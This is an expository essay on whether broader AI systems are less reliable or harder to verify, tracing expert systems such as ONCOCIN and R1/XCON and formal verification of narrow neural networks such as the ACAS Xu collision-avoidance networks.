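# Does generality trade off against reliability across the history of AI techniques?

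## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Many people who build, regulate or study artificial intelligence believe that the more a system can do, the less anyone can rely on it or check it in advance. The belief comes easily because most people would, with good reason, trust a pocket calculator sooner than a general assistant, the kind of chatbot that will draft a letter, explain a contract or write a program on request.

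A toy calculator that performs four operations on pairs of single digits has 400 possible problems, and a person could check every answer in an afternoon. An ordinary eight-digit calculator has about ten thousand trillion pairs of numbers for each operation, too many to test, but each problem has a definite right answer, and an engineer can prove that the circuit produces it. Neither method works for an AI assistant, because nobody can list all the messages people might type into it, and a request to make a letter friendlier has no agreed right answer to compare with the output. The philosopher Floridi (2025) draws the same contrast in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, where he says that the calculator is infallible only as long as it keeps to arithmetic of bounded precision.

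But the calculator and the assistant differ in more than breadth. Arithmetic is easier than explaining a contract. People designed the calculator's circuit step by step, whereas the assistant runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The calculator has also had half a century of refinement. Any of these differences might explain the difference in trust, even if breadth had no effect.

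### Breadth of tasks and breadth of inputs

A system's generality is the range of tasks its makers offer it for and the range of inputs it accepts. These often grow together, but not always. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, and they are narrow by task because they only drive. Their inputs vary widely, though, since a camera on a public street may pick up a parade or a mattress in the road.

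The hash function SHA-256, a standard routine that turns data into a short fingerprint, has an even narrower task but accepts practically any file. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) presents it as a model of useful specialisation, because its single job let experts study it thoroughly for decades. The variety of inputs hardly makes its output harder to check, because a published algorithm determines the correct fingerprint of every file, whereas no such rule determines the correct response to a mattress in the road.

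Counting a system's tasks is hard because the count depends on how the tasks are described. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", as "translation", or as predicting the next piece of text, which is all that the model computes. If its use is social media, the model looks very general, though by that standard an encryption routine is more general still, because it serves far more kinds of application. If its use is predicting text, the model looks like a single-purpose tool. El-Mhamdi and colleagues settle, with reservations, for counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. On this count, an enormous recommendation model with one function is specialised, however complicated its internal workings.

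Official usage of "general" is also loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to find binding sites or design peptides. A biologist might just as reasonably call all of that one task.

So no count of tasks will rank every AI system by generality, though some pairs are easy to rank. If one system attempts every task another does and more, it is more general, however finely we divide the tasks. These comparisons provide the strongest evidence.

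A system can have broad knowledge and a narrow purpose. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of a machine translator, which developers train on text about a vast range of subjects but which only translates from one language into another. This combination is now common. A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many tasks. A specialist model is one that they build or adapt for a single task or field, often from a general model. For example, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI made o1-ioi, its entrant for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, by continuing to train its general model o1 with an emphasis on hard programming problems.

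### Reliability, and how anyone could show it

Reliability is how dependably a system does what its makers intend, under stated conditions and over repeated use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts a similar international definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only when someone has specified what counts as a failure, where and how the system will operate, and what the evidence is. The evidence also stops being valid when those conditions materially change.

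A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it may run, such as certain roads, weather or patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. Robustness is the ability to keep up performance across varied circumstances, and NIST defines it separately from reliability. Much of the dispute about breadth depends on that distinction, because a narrow system can have a flawless record inside its domain and fail just outside it. Narrowness looks safe if we count only the failures inside the domain, but it may not if we also count those just outside, where users stray without noticing.

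An average success rate also leaves out how the successes are spread. Suppose a steady agent always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while an erratic agent succeeds, on average, four times in five on every task. Both score 80%. Users soon learn which two tasks not to give the steady agent. If they run the erratic agent five times on the same task, the chance that it succeeds in all five is only about a third. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four dimensions of reliability separately from capability. One of them is consistency, the degree to which a system gives the same outcome when someone repeats the same task.

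Abstention, which means declining to answer or act when unsure, also makes reliability harder to measure. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion. That seems right, but a system can also achieve a low failure rate by abstaining on every hard case, so a failure rate means little without the share of cases attempted.

To show that a system is reliable, an engineer needs a specification, a statement of correct behaviour that is precise enough to check against. Verification means showing, by proof or testing, that the system meets its specification. A system can pass verification and still be unsuitable if the specification is wrong. NIST uses the word "validation" for evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of its intended use.

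Certification is a formal decision by a responsible body that the evidence suffices for a stated use. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation ISO, defines it slightly more narrowly, as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. Neither definition requires perfection. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

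A worst-case guarantee is a proof that covers every permitted input, whereas a test measures an average over a sample. That average applies to other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the sample. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar inputs is below about 0.3%. Supporting the aviation figure of one failure per billion hours with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure.

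Average accuracy and certainty can rank systems in opposite orders. Floridi defines certainty by the worst case, as one minus the highest probability of error on any single input. Suppose a program answers a million possible questions correctly except for one, which it always gets wrong. If people ask each question equally often, its average accuracy is 99.9999%, but its certainty is zero. A program that errs one time in ten on every question has an accuracy of 90% and a certainty of 0.9. The first program is plainly better for most purposes, but whether it is better in a reactor depends on the consequences of its one wrong answer.

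### Three separate claims

The popular belief that generality trades off against reliability combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a broader system fails more often than a narrower one on the same task. The second is that the broader a system is, the harder it is to show in advance that it will behave correctly. The third is that the difficulty is inherent to breadth and will persist as techniques improve.

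The claim about verification can hold even if the claim about failure does not. In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, a small program checks each prescription against a table of 5,000 dangerous pairs of drugs. A pharmacist can read the table, and a programmer can prove that the program flags every pair in it. Over a year, the program still misses 40 of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, because its specification covers neither unlisted pairs nor the kidney conditions that doctors mention in their notes. A general assistant that reads the whole record misses ten of the same 1,000, with no more false alarms. But nobody could have predicted which ten it would miss, and nobody can prove that it will catch a given pair in the future.

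The writers who address the question most directly tend to defend different parts of the claim. Floridi conjectures a fixed limit on how far worst-case certainty and scope can rise together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that specialised systems are easier to specify, audit and secure. Drexler would divide large jobs among task-focused components that developers can test separately, but he doesn't object to a component having broad knowledge.

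On the other side, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1985) that the expert systems of their day, programs that applied hand-written knowledge within one specialty, failed on unforeseen problems because they lacked common sense. They proposed a very large store of general knowledge as the remedy. Today's advocates of broad training point to scaling laws, the observed gains in performance as models and their training data grow. They can also appeal to Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that estimating three or more quantities jointly can lower the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this argument compelling but reject its conclusion, arguing that it ignores the amount of computation needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

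Lenat and Floridi could both be right. Lenat's complaint was about failures in use, and Floridi's is about what anyone can guarantee.

Case histories are evidence about failure and verification, but they can do little to settle the claim about permanence. If nobody managed to verify a long series of broad systems, the reason could be a permanent limit or just immature technique. Proving the claim would take a theorem. A single broad system with a real worst-case guarantee would refute its strong form, although people would surely argue over whether the system was broad enough to count. Floridi accepts that such a counterexample would refute the conjecture. If forced to choose, he leans towards thinking it will survive as an empirical regularity, neither proved nor refuted.

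### Why history is an awkward test

AI systems grew broader over seventy years, but breadth never changed alone, so the historical record cannot by itself show whether breadth made them less reliable. Floridi's own comparison is between symbolic AI, dated roughly 1956 to 2010, and generative AI, from about 2017 onwards. Between the two, the source of knowledge changed from hand-made rules to large bodies of data, inputs changed from structured records to raw text and images, and deterministic search gave way to sampling from probabilities. A reader who finds proofs for symbolic systems and none for generative ones cannot tell whether the difference is due to breadth or to the neural network. Evidence from a neural network with one narrow task would help to separate these explanations.

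These confusions bias the comparison in different directions. People tend to give broader systems harder tasks, so raw failure rates make breadth look worse than it is. Broader systems are also mostly newer, with more data, money and computing power behind them, which makes breadth look better. The move from written rules to learned behaviour made programs of any scope harder to read, and it happened to coincide with the growth in scope. Sometimes poor reliability may even cause narrow scope. A company that cannot make its product reliable everywhere will offer it only where it can, so a small operating domain can result from reliability problems as well as reduce them.

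The most informative comparisons hold something constant. One design gives a broad and a narrow system the same task. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians in a blinded comparison rated a specialised clinical tool above three general models on accuracy and other measures. An earlier evaluation that included the same tool had favoured the general models. This design does not control for technique, and a clinical product may differ from a chatbot in the sources it searches or how it presents an answer, either of which could affect physicians' ratings.

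A stricter design holds the technique fixed too. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compares medical models with the general models that developers adapted to make them, such as MedGemma with Gemma 3, on questions that require critical reading of biomedical articles. Because an adapted model keeps so much of the original, a gap between the two has few explanations besides specialisation. Some pairs scored about the same, and in several cases the general model scored higher, although the researchers had expected the medical models to do better.

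That result concerns only failure rates. Verification concerns what can be proved about a model before it is used. For a pair like MedGemma and Gemma 3, very little can be proved about either model, because the specialised one has a different purpose but is still a large neural network.

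## Expert systems: rules that could be checked, and what happened as they grew

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as written rules. A person can read every rule, unlike the learned numbers inside a neural network such as MedGemma. We can therefore use the expert systems of the 1980s to see how much checking can achieve when people can read a program, and whether checking still works after the program has grown.

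An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, most of which take the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The interpreter compares the conditions with the facts of a case and applies the rules that fit. To fill the knowledge base, a programmer called a knowledge engineer questions specialists and turns their answers into rules. Errors can enter when a specialist forgets a case, the engineer misunderstands an answer, or either of them mistypes a rule.

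ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford, advised doctors whose cancer patients were receiving experimental treatments. Each treatment followed a protocol that specified the drugs, visits and tests, and when doctors should change a dose. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) gives one of ONCOCIN's rules, number 75, which covers every drug in two chemotherapy combinations, MOPP and PAVe. In paraphrase, the rule is that if a patient is starting the first cycle of treatment after an abandoned one, and blood counts give no reason to lower the dose, the dose should be 75% of the previous one.

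To set a dose, ONCOCIN tries only the rules that determine that dose for the given drug and treatment. It first tries any rules that fix the value by definition, then the ordinary rules, and then a default rule if none of those applies. It stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold and uses the value that rule gives.

### How the rule checker worked

Suwa and colleagues wrote a program to check ONCOCIN's rules because they did not think trial runs were enough. Even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors, and an unfinished system may not run at all. Their checker examined the rules directly, so it needed neither test cases nor a working interpreter.

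It first sorted the rules into groups, so that all the rules in a group set the same quantity for the same drug and treatment. This let it deal with each group separately. For each one it collected every condition that any of the rules mentioned and built a table with a row for every possible combination of answers. It then worked out which rules applied in each row and looked for four kinds of fault:

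- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different answers.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same answer.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same answer, but one has extra conditions. If one rule halves the dose whenever blood counts are low, a second that halves it for low counts in the first cycle adds nothing.
- Missing rule: no rule applies.

Their worked example concerns the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in a combination called CVP. A system builder had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had caused errors. The group has seven rules and three conditions. Two of the conditions are numbers, such as the current cycle number, but the rules mention only the value 1, so the checker only has to distinguish 1 from any other value. With three yes-or-no conditions, the table has eight rows.

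| Do blood counts allow a full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, then 76 as default | No fault |
| No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 as default | No fault |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82, then 76 as default | No fault |
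| No | No | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | 76 as default | No fault |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 give different doses in the first row, but they do not conflict, because ONCOCIN uses a default rule only when the others have failed. Rules 600 and 69 conflict because both cap the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, but only rule 69 also reduces it for poor blood counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that fits, so a patient's dose would have depended on which of the two it tried first. The two empty rows both describe patients who need a lower dose because of their blood counts and are not in the first cycle after radiation. The system had no rule for these patients.

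Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table. Three conditions give 8 rows, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Sorting the rules into groups limits this growth. Fifty separate decisions with three conditions each need only 400 rows in total, whereas a single decision that depended on all 150 conditions would need more than 10^45. So a rule base can grow to cover many more drugs and treatments and stay checkable, as long as each decision depends on only a few facts.

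### What a clean table leaves open

Many of the faults the checker flagged were harmless. Suwa and colleagues point out that a conflict is the only fault between existing rules that is certain to be an error. Redundant rules do no damage in ONCOCIN until someone edits one and forgets the other. They are more dangerous in systems that add up evidence for a conclusion, where two copies of a rule count the same evidence twice.

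Some empty rows also describe patients who cannot exist. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1984), a later version of Suwa and colleagues' account, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. The checker could not recognise impossible combinations, so it displayed every suspected fault and left the specialist to judge which were real.

The checker was still useful while the team was building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies that generally arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions. When the team discussed why the combination made no sense, they realised that several of their yes-or-no questions were alternative answers to a single question.

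But this checking doesn't test whether the rules are medically correct. If someone had typed 175% instead of 75% in rule 75, the table would have been just as complete and consistent. The checker also couldn't detect that the rules left out something important, because it took the table's columns from the conditions already in the rules. If no rule in a group mentions kidney function, the table has no column for it, so no empty row reveals the omission. Finding either error takes a doctor or experience with real patients.

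### R1 goes to work at Digital

R1, later renamed XCON, shows what happened when an expert system was extended to new tasks over several years of commercial use. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computer systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors worked out whether the parts on an order would fit together, what was missing and where everything should go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

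John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took on the problem in December 1978 for a single model, the VAX-11/780. This narrow first task made it possible to build something that worked. The obvious alternative, Digital's PDP-11 range, was a bigger and more serious problem for the company, but it had more than ten times as many components and more ambiguous constraints on combining them. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott judged that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if the project had started with the PDP-11.

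A demonstration version in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September the system had 750. McDermott was surprised to find that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

That autumn Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the output in batches of ten. The first order took them eight hours, the second took two, and the others took about an hour each. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than the human configurers worked out. The experts concluded that R1 was likely to do a better job than people, whose attention lapses.

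At least 38 of the 50 orders must have been free of known mistakes. McDermott and Digital's engineers corrected the errors after each batch, so this count covers different versions of the program. Fifty orders is also a small sample, and even a perfect result would have been compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

Digital began to use R1 regularly in January 1980, with a technical editor checking each configuration before assembly. After the test, people at the company had expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer investigated each report and found five causes, in roughly equal numbers:

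- a wrong description of a component
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order data that staff gave to R1
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

Only the first three were faults in R1. If each report concerned one order and had one cause, faults in R1 affected about 24% of orders. This rough estimate leaves out any errors the staff missed, but it implies a success rate close to the 75% that McDermott had promised for September 1979 and well below the 90% that Digital had come to expect. McDermott explained that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

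Another complaint was about something R1 did as specified. If an order lacked a necessary component, R1 added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. In July 1980 a factory manager explained that this made its output unusable for assembling incomplete orders, about a fifth of the total. The factory preferred to build what it could from the parts ordered while it asked the customer about the rest. Comparing R1's rules with one another could not have uncovered this problem, because the specification itself did not match how the factory worked. McDermott's team fixed it by having R1 configure such orders twice, once with the extra parts and once without.

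### From 750 rules to 6,200

The number of rules is only a loose guide to how much R1 could do. In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote it in a newer rule language. The new version could do some things the old one couldn't, yet it had about 500 rules instead of 750, because the group had removed unnecessary tests and replaced clusters of overlapping rules with general ones. McDermott had found that adding rules piecemeal, as experts remembered them, tends to produce a convoluted program that is hard to follow.

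R1 then began growing again, reaching about 850 rules by December 1980 through new abilities, such as planning the layout of a computer room, and repairs prompted by problem reports. It had taken on a second model, the VAX-11/750, in October. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online textbook chapter that draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott, gives about 2,000 rules for 1982 and 3,300 for November 1983. By then R1 could configure every Digital system that sold in significant numbers, including the PDP-11s, which would have been too hard to start with. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 rules, with about half of them changing every year.

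The accounts suggest that reliability rose over the same period. Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that XCON had become far superior to the system the company received in 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of teaching notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%. This figure is second-hand, and "accuracy" may not mean the same as an absence of complaints from the factory, so the gap between it and the 1980 estimate shouldn't be read as a measure of improvement.

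XCON thus became more dependable as it became broader, which is weak evidence against the claim that broader systems fail more often. The evidence is weak because XCON also received seven years of corrections, which might have produced an even better system if Digital had kept to one machine. A proper test would compare the error rate on VAX-11/780 orders just before and just after Digital added each new model to the system, but neither McDermott nor Polit gives those figures.

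### Satisfactory, and harder to change

Soloway and colleagues described XCON's performance in 1987 as satisfactory but reported that the system was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) thought R1's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid, and cited Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers had needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain a version with about 1,000 rules.

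XCON's rules changed so quickly that the difficulty of changing them is hard to separate from the difficulty of verifying them, though the two are not quite the same. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, engineers alter about 60 a week. Even a thorough review of the whole rule base in January would no longer apply to half of the rules by December.

XCON's rules also depended on one another, unlike ONCOCIN's. In ONCOCIN, a rule reads a few facts and sets one value, so a table can show everything a group of rules might do. In XCON, a rule changes the description of a half-configured computer, and the new description determines which rules fit next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. Suppose one rule puts a module in a slot that another rule will need 300 steps later. The two rules never apply in the same situation, so a table like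 ONCOCIN's would show no fault. McDermott reduced this problem by grouping rules by subtask, but the subtasks all configured the same computer.

Breadth explains only part of the trouble. It meant that each new model added its own components and exceptions. But Digital also kept changing its existing products, which would have burdened a system for even a single model, and years of patching had made the rules harder to follow. In the 1980 rewrite, engineers had already removed much of the clutter without giving up any of the program's abilities. Digital followed the same reasoning in 1987, trying to make a broad system manageable by organising it better rather than treating breadth itself as the fault. Its engineers designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and were writing XCON's successor in it. While the successor was still being built, Soloway and colleagues assessed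 how much easier it could be to maintain.

McDermott had raised a different worry in 1981. He suspected that many of R1's supporters at Digital thought of it as an ordinary program, which engineers would eventually finish and rid of bugs. He thought of it as more like a human expert, who keeps making occasional mistakes throughout a career, and wondered whether a large company would give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

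### Too narrow, or too large?

Lenat and colleagues called expert systems brittle because the systems failed on unforeseen problems, and they attributed these failures to narrowness. A person in an unfamiliar situation can fall back on general knowledge or reason by analogy with something better known, but a program with only the rules of one specialty can do neither. Lenat and colleagues intended Cyc, their store of common-sense knowledge, to let programs do both.

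The impossible patients in ONCOCIN's tables fit this explanation well. A checker that prompts a cancer specialist for a pregnant man's dose lacks the common knowledge that men don't get pregnant.

A lack of general knowledge explains R1's failures less well. Three of the five causes behind the problem reports were gaps or errors in specialised knowledge, and a program could not work out from general knowledge how many slots a particular Digital interface needs. Common sense might have caught some of the errors in the order data. It would not necessarily have prevented the dispute over missing components, since McDermott had the common sense that Cyc was meant to provide, and the factory's complaint still came as a shock to him. General knowledge would also have done little for the maintainers of 1987, whose program worked but was difficult to change.

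Cyc long outlasted the fashion for expert systems. Work began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and moved in 1994 to a new company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until his death in 2023. Over those decades its staff wrote millions of statements about the everyday world, largely by hand. They divided the statements into contexts called microtheories, each meant to be internally consistent, although one might contradict another. For instance, vampires do not exist in one microtheory but do exist in another about the world of *Dracula*. Like ONCOCIN's grouping of rules by drug and treatment, this division lets people look for contradictions in one small part at a time.

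To test the hypothesis about brittleness, researchers would need to give the same unforeseen problems to two copies of an expert system, one with Cyc's general knowledge added, and count each copy's failures. Cyc became famous for its size and ambition, not for a result of this kind, and it never became the shared foundation for expert systems that its founders had hoped for. Breadth may well cure brittleness, as they believed, even if writing down common sense by hand is too slow a way to achieve it. Researchers later tried to get the same breadth by training neural networks on very large and varied collections of data.

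## Two narrow neural networks: aircraft collision avoidance and Go

Narrow neural networks show whether a limited task is enough to make a learned system dependable. Researchers have studied two unusually thoroughly. One advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and researchers have proved mathematically that it behaves correctly in certain kinds of encounter. The other plays the board game Go better than any human, yet loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

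### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby one, the intruder, to choose among five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table, but it needed more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it wouldn't fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They trained prototype neural networks as a possible replacement, and these fit in less than three megabytes.

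Seven variables describe an encounter. The developers restricted two of them, allowing nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore has only five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

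A network contains 300 units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so there are always untested encounters between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that can cover all of them.

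### How Reluplex checks a property

The user states a property as a region of inputs and an output that must never occur there. For example, the region might be all encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, and the forbidden output might be "clear of conflict". Reluplex then looks for an input in the region that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample to the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

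The method relies on each unit having only two modes. A unit is on when it passes its sum along and off when it passes on zero. Once we fix the mode of every unit, the network reduces to linear equations. A linear solver, a standard kind of program, can find numbers that satisfy the equations and limits, or show that none exist.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and two units. Unit A receives x, unit B receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Suppose we want to prove that the output never reaches 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

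| Unit A | Unit B | Values of x that fit | Output | Can it reach 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 | No |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 | No |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | No |

With four small calculations, we have checked infinitely many values of x. If we instead forbid outputs of 0.5 or more, the second row has a solution at x = 0.5, which is a counterexample.

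Each added unit doubles the number of rows, as in ONCOCIN's tables of rules. Three hundred units give about 10^90 rows, far too many to try. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by working out limits on the numbers inside the network. If x is between 0.2 and 1, for instance, unit A must be on and unit B must be off, so only one row remains. In the ACAS Xu networks, fixing about a tenth of the units as on or off often determined all the others.

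Reluplex also puts off dividing the problem into cases. It guesses all the numbers, then repairs any inconsistencies. To look for an output of at least 0.5 in the small network, it starts with every number at zero and raises the output to 0.5. Unit A must then pass on 0.5, so it must receive 0.5, so x must be 0.5. Unit B now receives −0.5 and correctly passes on zero. Reluplex has found the counterexample without dividing the problem into cases. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit.

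These shortcuts don't always work. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### What they proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
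| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
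| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total.

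The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, so the property was a poor statement of what the system should do. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and retraining was to correct it.

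The proofs cover less than the short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and at high speeds. Property 7 covers practically every encounter its network could face, but Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. All ten properties concern only the networks' advice. Whether aircraft that follow the advice will avoid each other also depends on how they move, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

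Even so, these are worst-case guarantees about a neural network, which shows that learned behaviour does not always rule out proof.

### How far such proofs reach now

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems. Some of its checks originally took days, but the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each check.

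The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Researchers had chosen the problems as useful tests, and many covered only very small regions of input, so the 94% success rate doesn't mean that tools can settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask.

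Modern designs are still hard to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, which classify pictures using the same basic design as today's language models. They were cut down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and they classify about 60% of small test pictures correctly.

Networks that process language are harder still to verify. One set of verification problems uses networks of about 4,000 parameters that recognise certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, 30 of which serve as the network's inputs, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

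The tools themselves can be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### Proofs about ideal numbers, programs that round

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network performs thousands or millions of such steps, and different chips may carry them out in different orders. A network that stays within a limit in exact arithmetic might therefore exceed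 it when it runs on an aircraft's computer.

Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

The competition's organisers ran into the same difficulty when deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years they had allowed tiny violations of the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an acceptable counterexample to it. In 2026 they required inputs to meet the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This made the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still get different verdicts elsewhere.

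Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a stricter limit than they need. If a score must stay below 1,500, a proof that it stays below 1,400 leaves room for rounding. The problem therefore affects the proofs most when a network operates close to a limit. PyRAT, which came third, can also account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Why proofs about pictures cover only small changes

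An engineer can describe "an intruder straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can do the same for "a picture of a cat" with pixel values. Cats appear in many positions and kinds of light, so two photographs of the same cat may have almost no pixel values in common.

Researchers therefore start from a picture that a person has already labelled. They assume that a very small change to the pixels won't change what the picture shows, and try to prove that the network's label stays the same under every change up to that size. This property is called local robustness. Katz and colleagues also tested it on ACAS Xu, around five arbitrary encounters. For one encounter, making the region tested around it ten times as wide in each direction increased the proof time from six seconds to about four hours.

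In the 2026 competition, many picture problems allow each colour value to change by between 1 and 8 steps on a scale of 255. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to make it easier to prove that such changes won't cause errors. One network correctly classified 83.5% of small pictures from ten categories. For 66% of the pictures, a tool could also prove that no change of up to two steps would make the network wrong. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of eight steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

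Faster tools would raise the share of pictures with a proof, but each proof still wouldn't cover much more. If the permitted changes are large enough, some of the changed pictures really do show something else, and the original label is wrong for them. The proof also depends on a person having labelled the original picture correctly. For a new, unlabelled picture from a camera, a tool might prove that the permitted changes don't alter the network's answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

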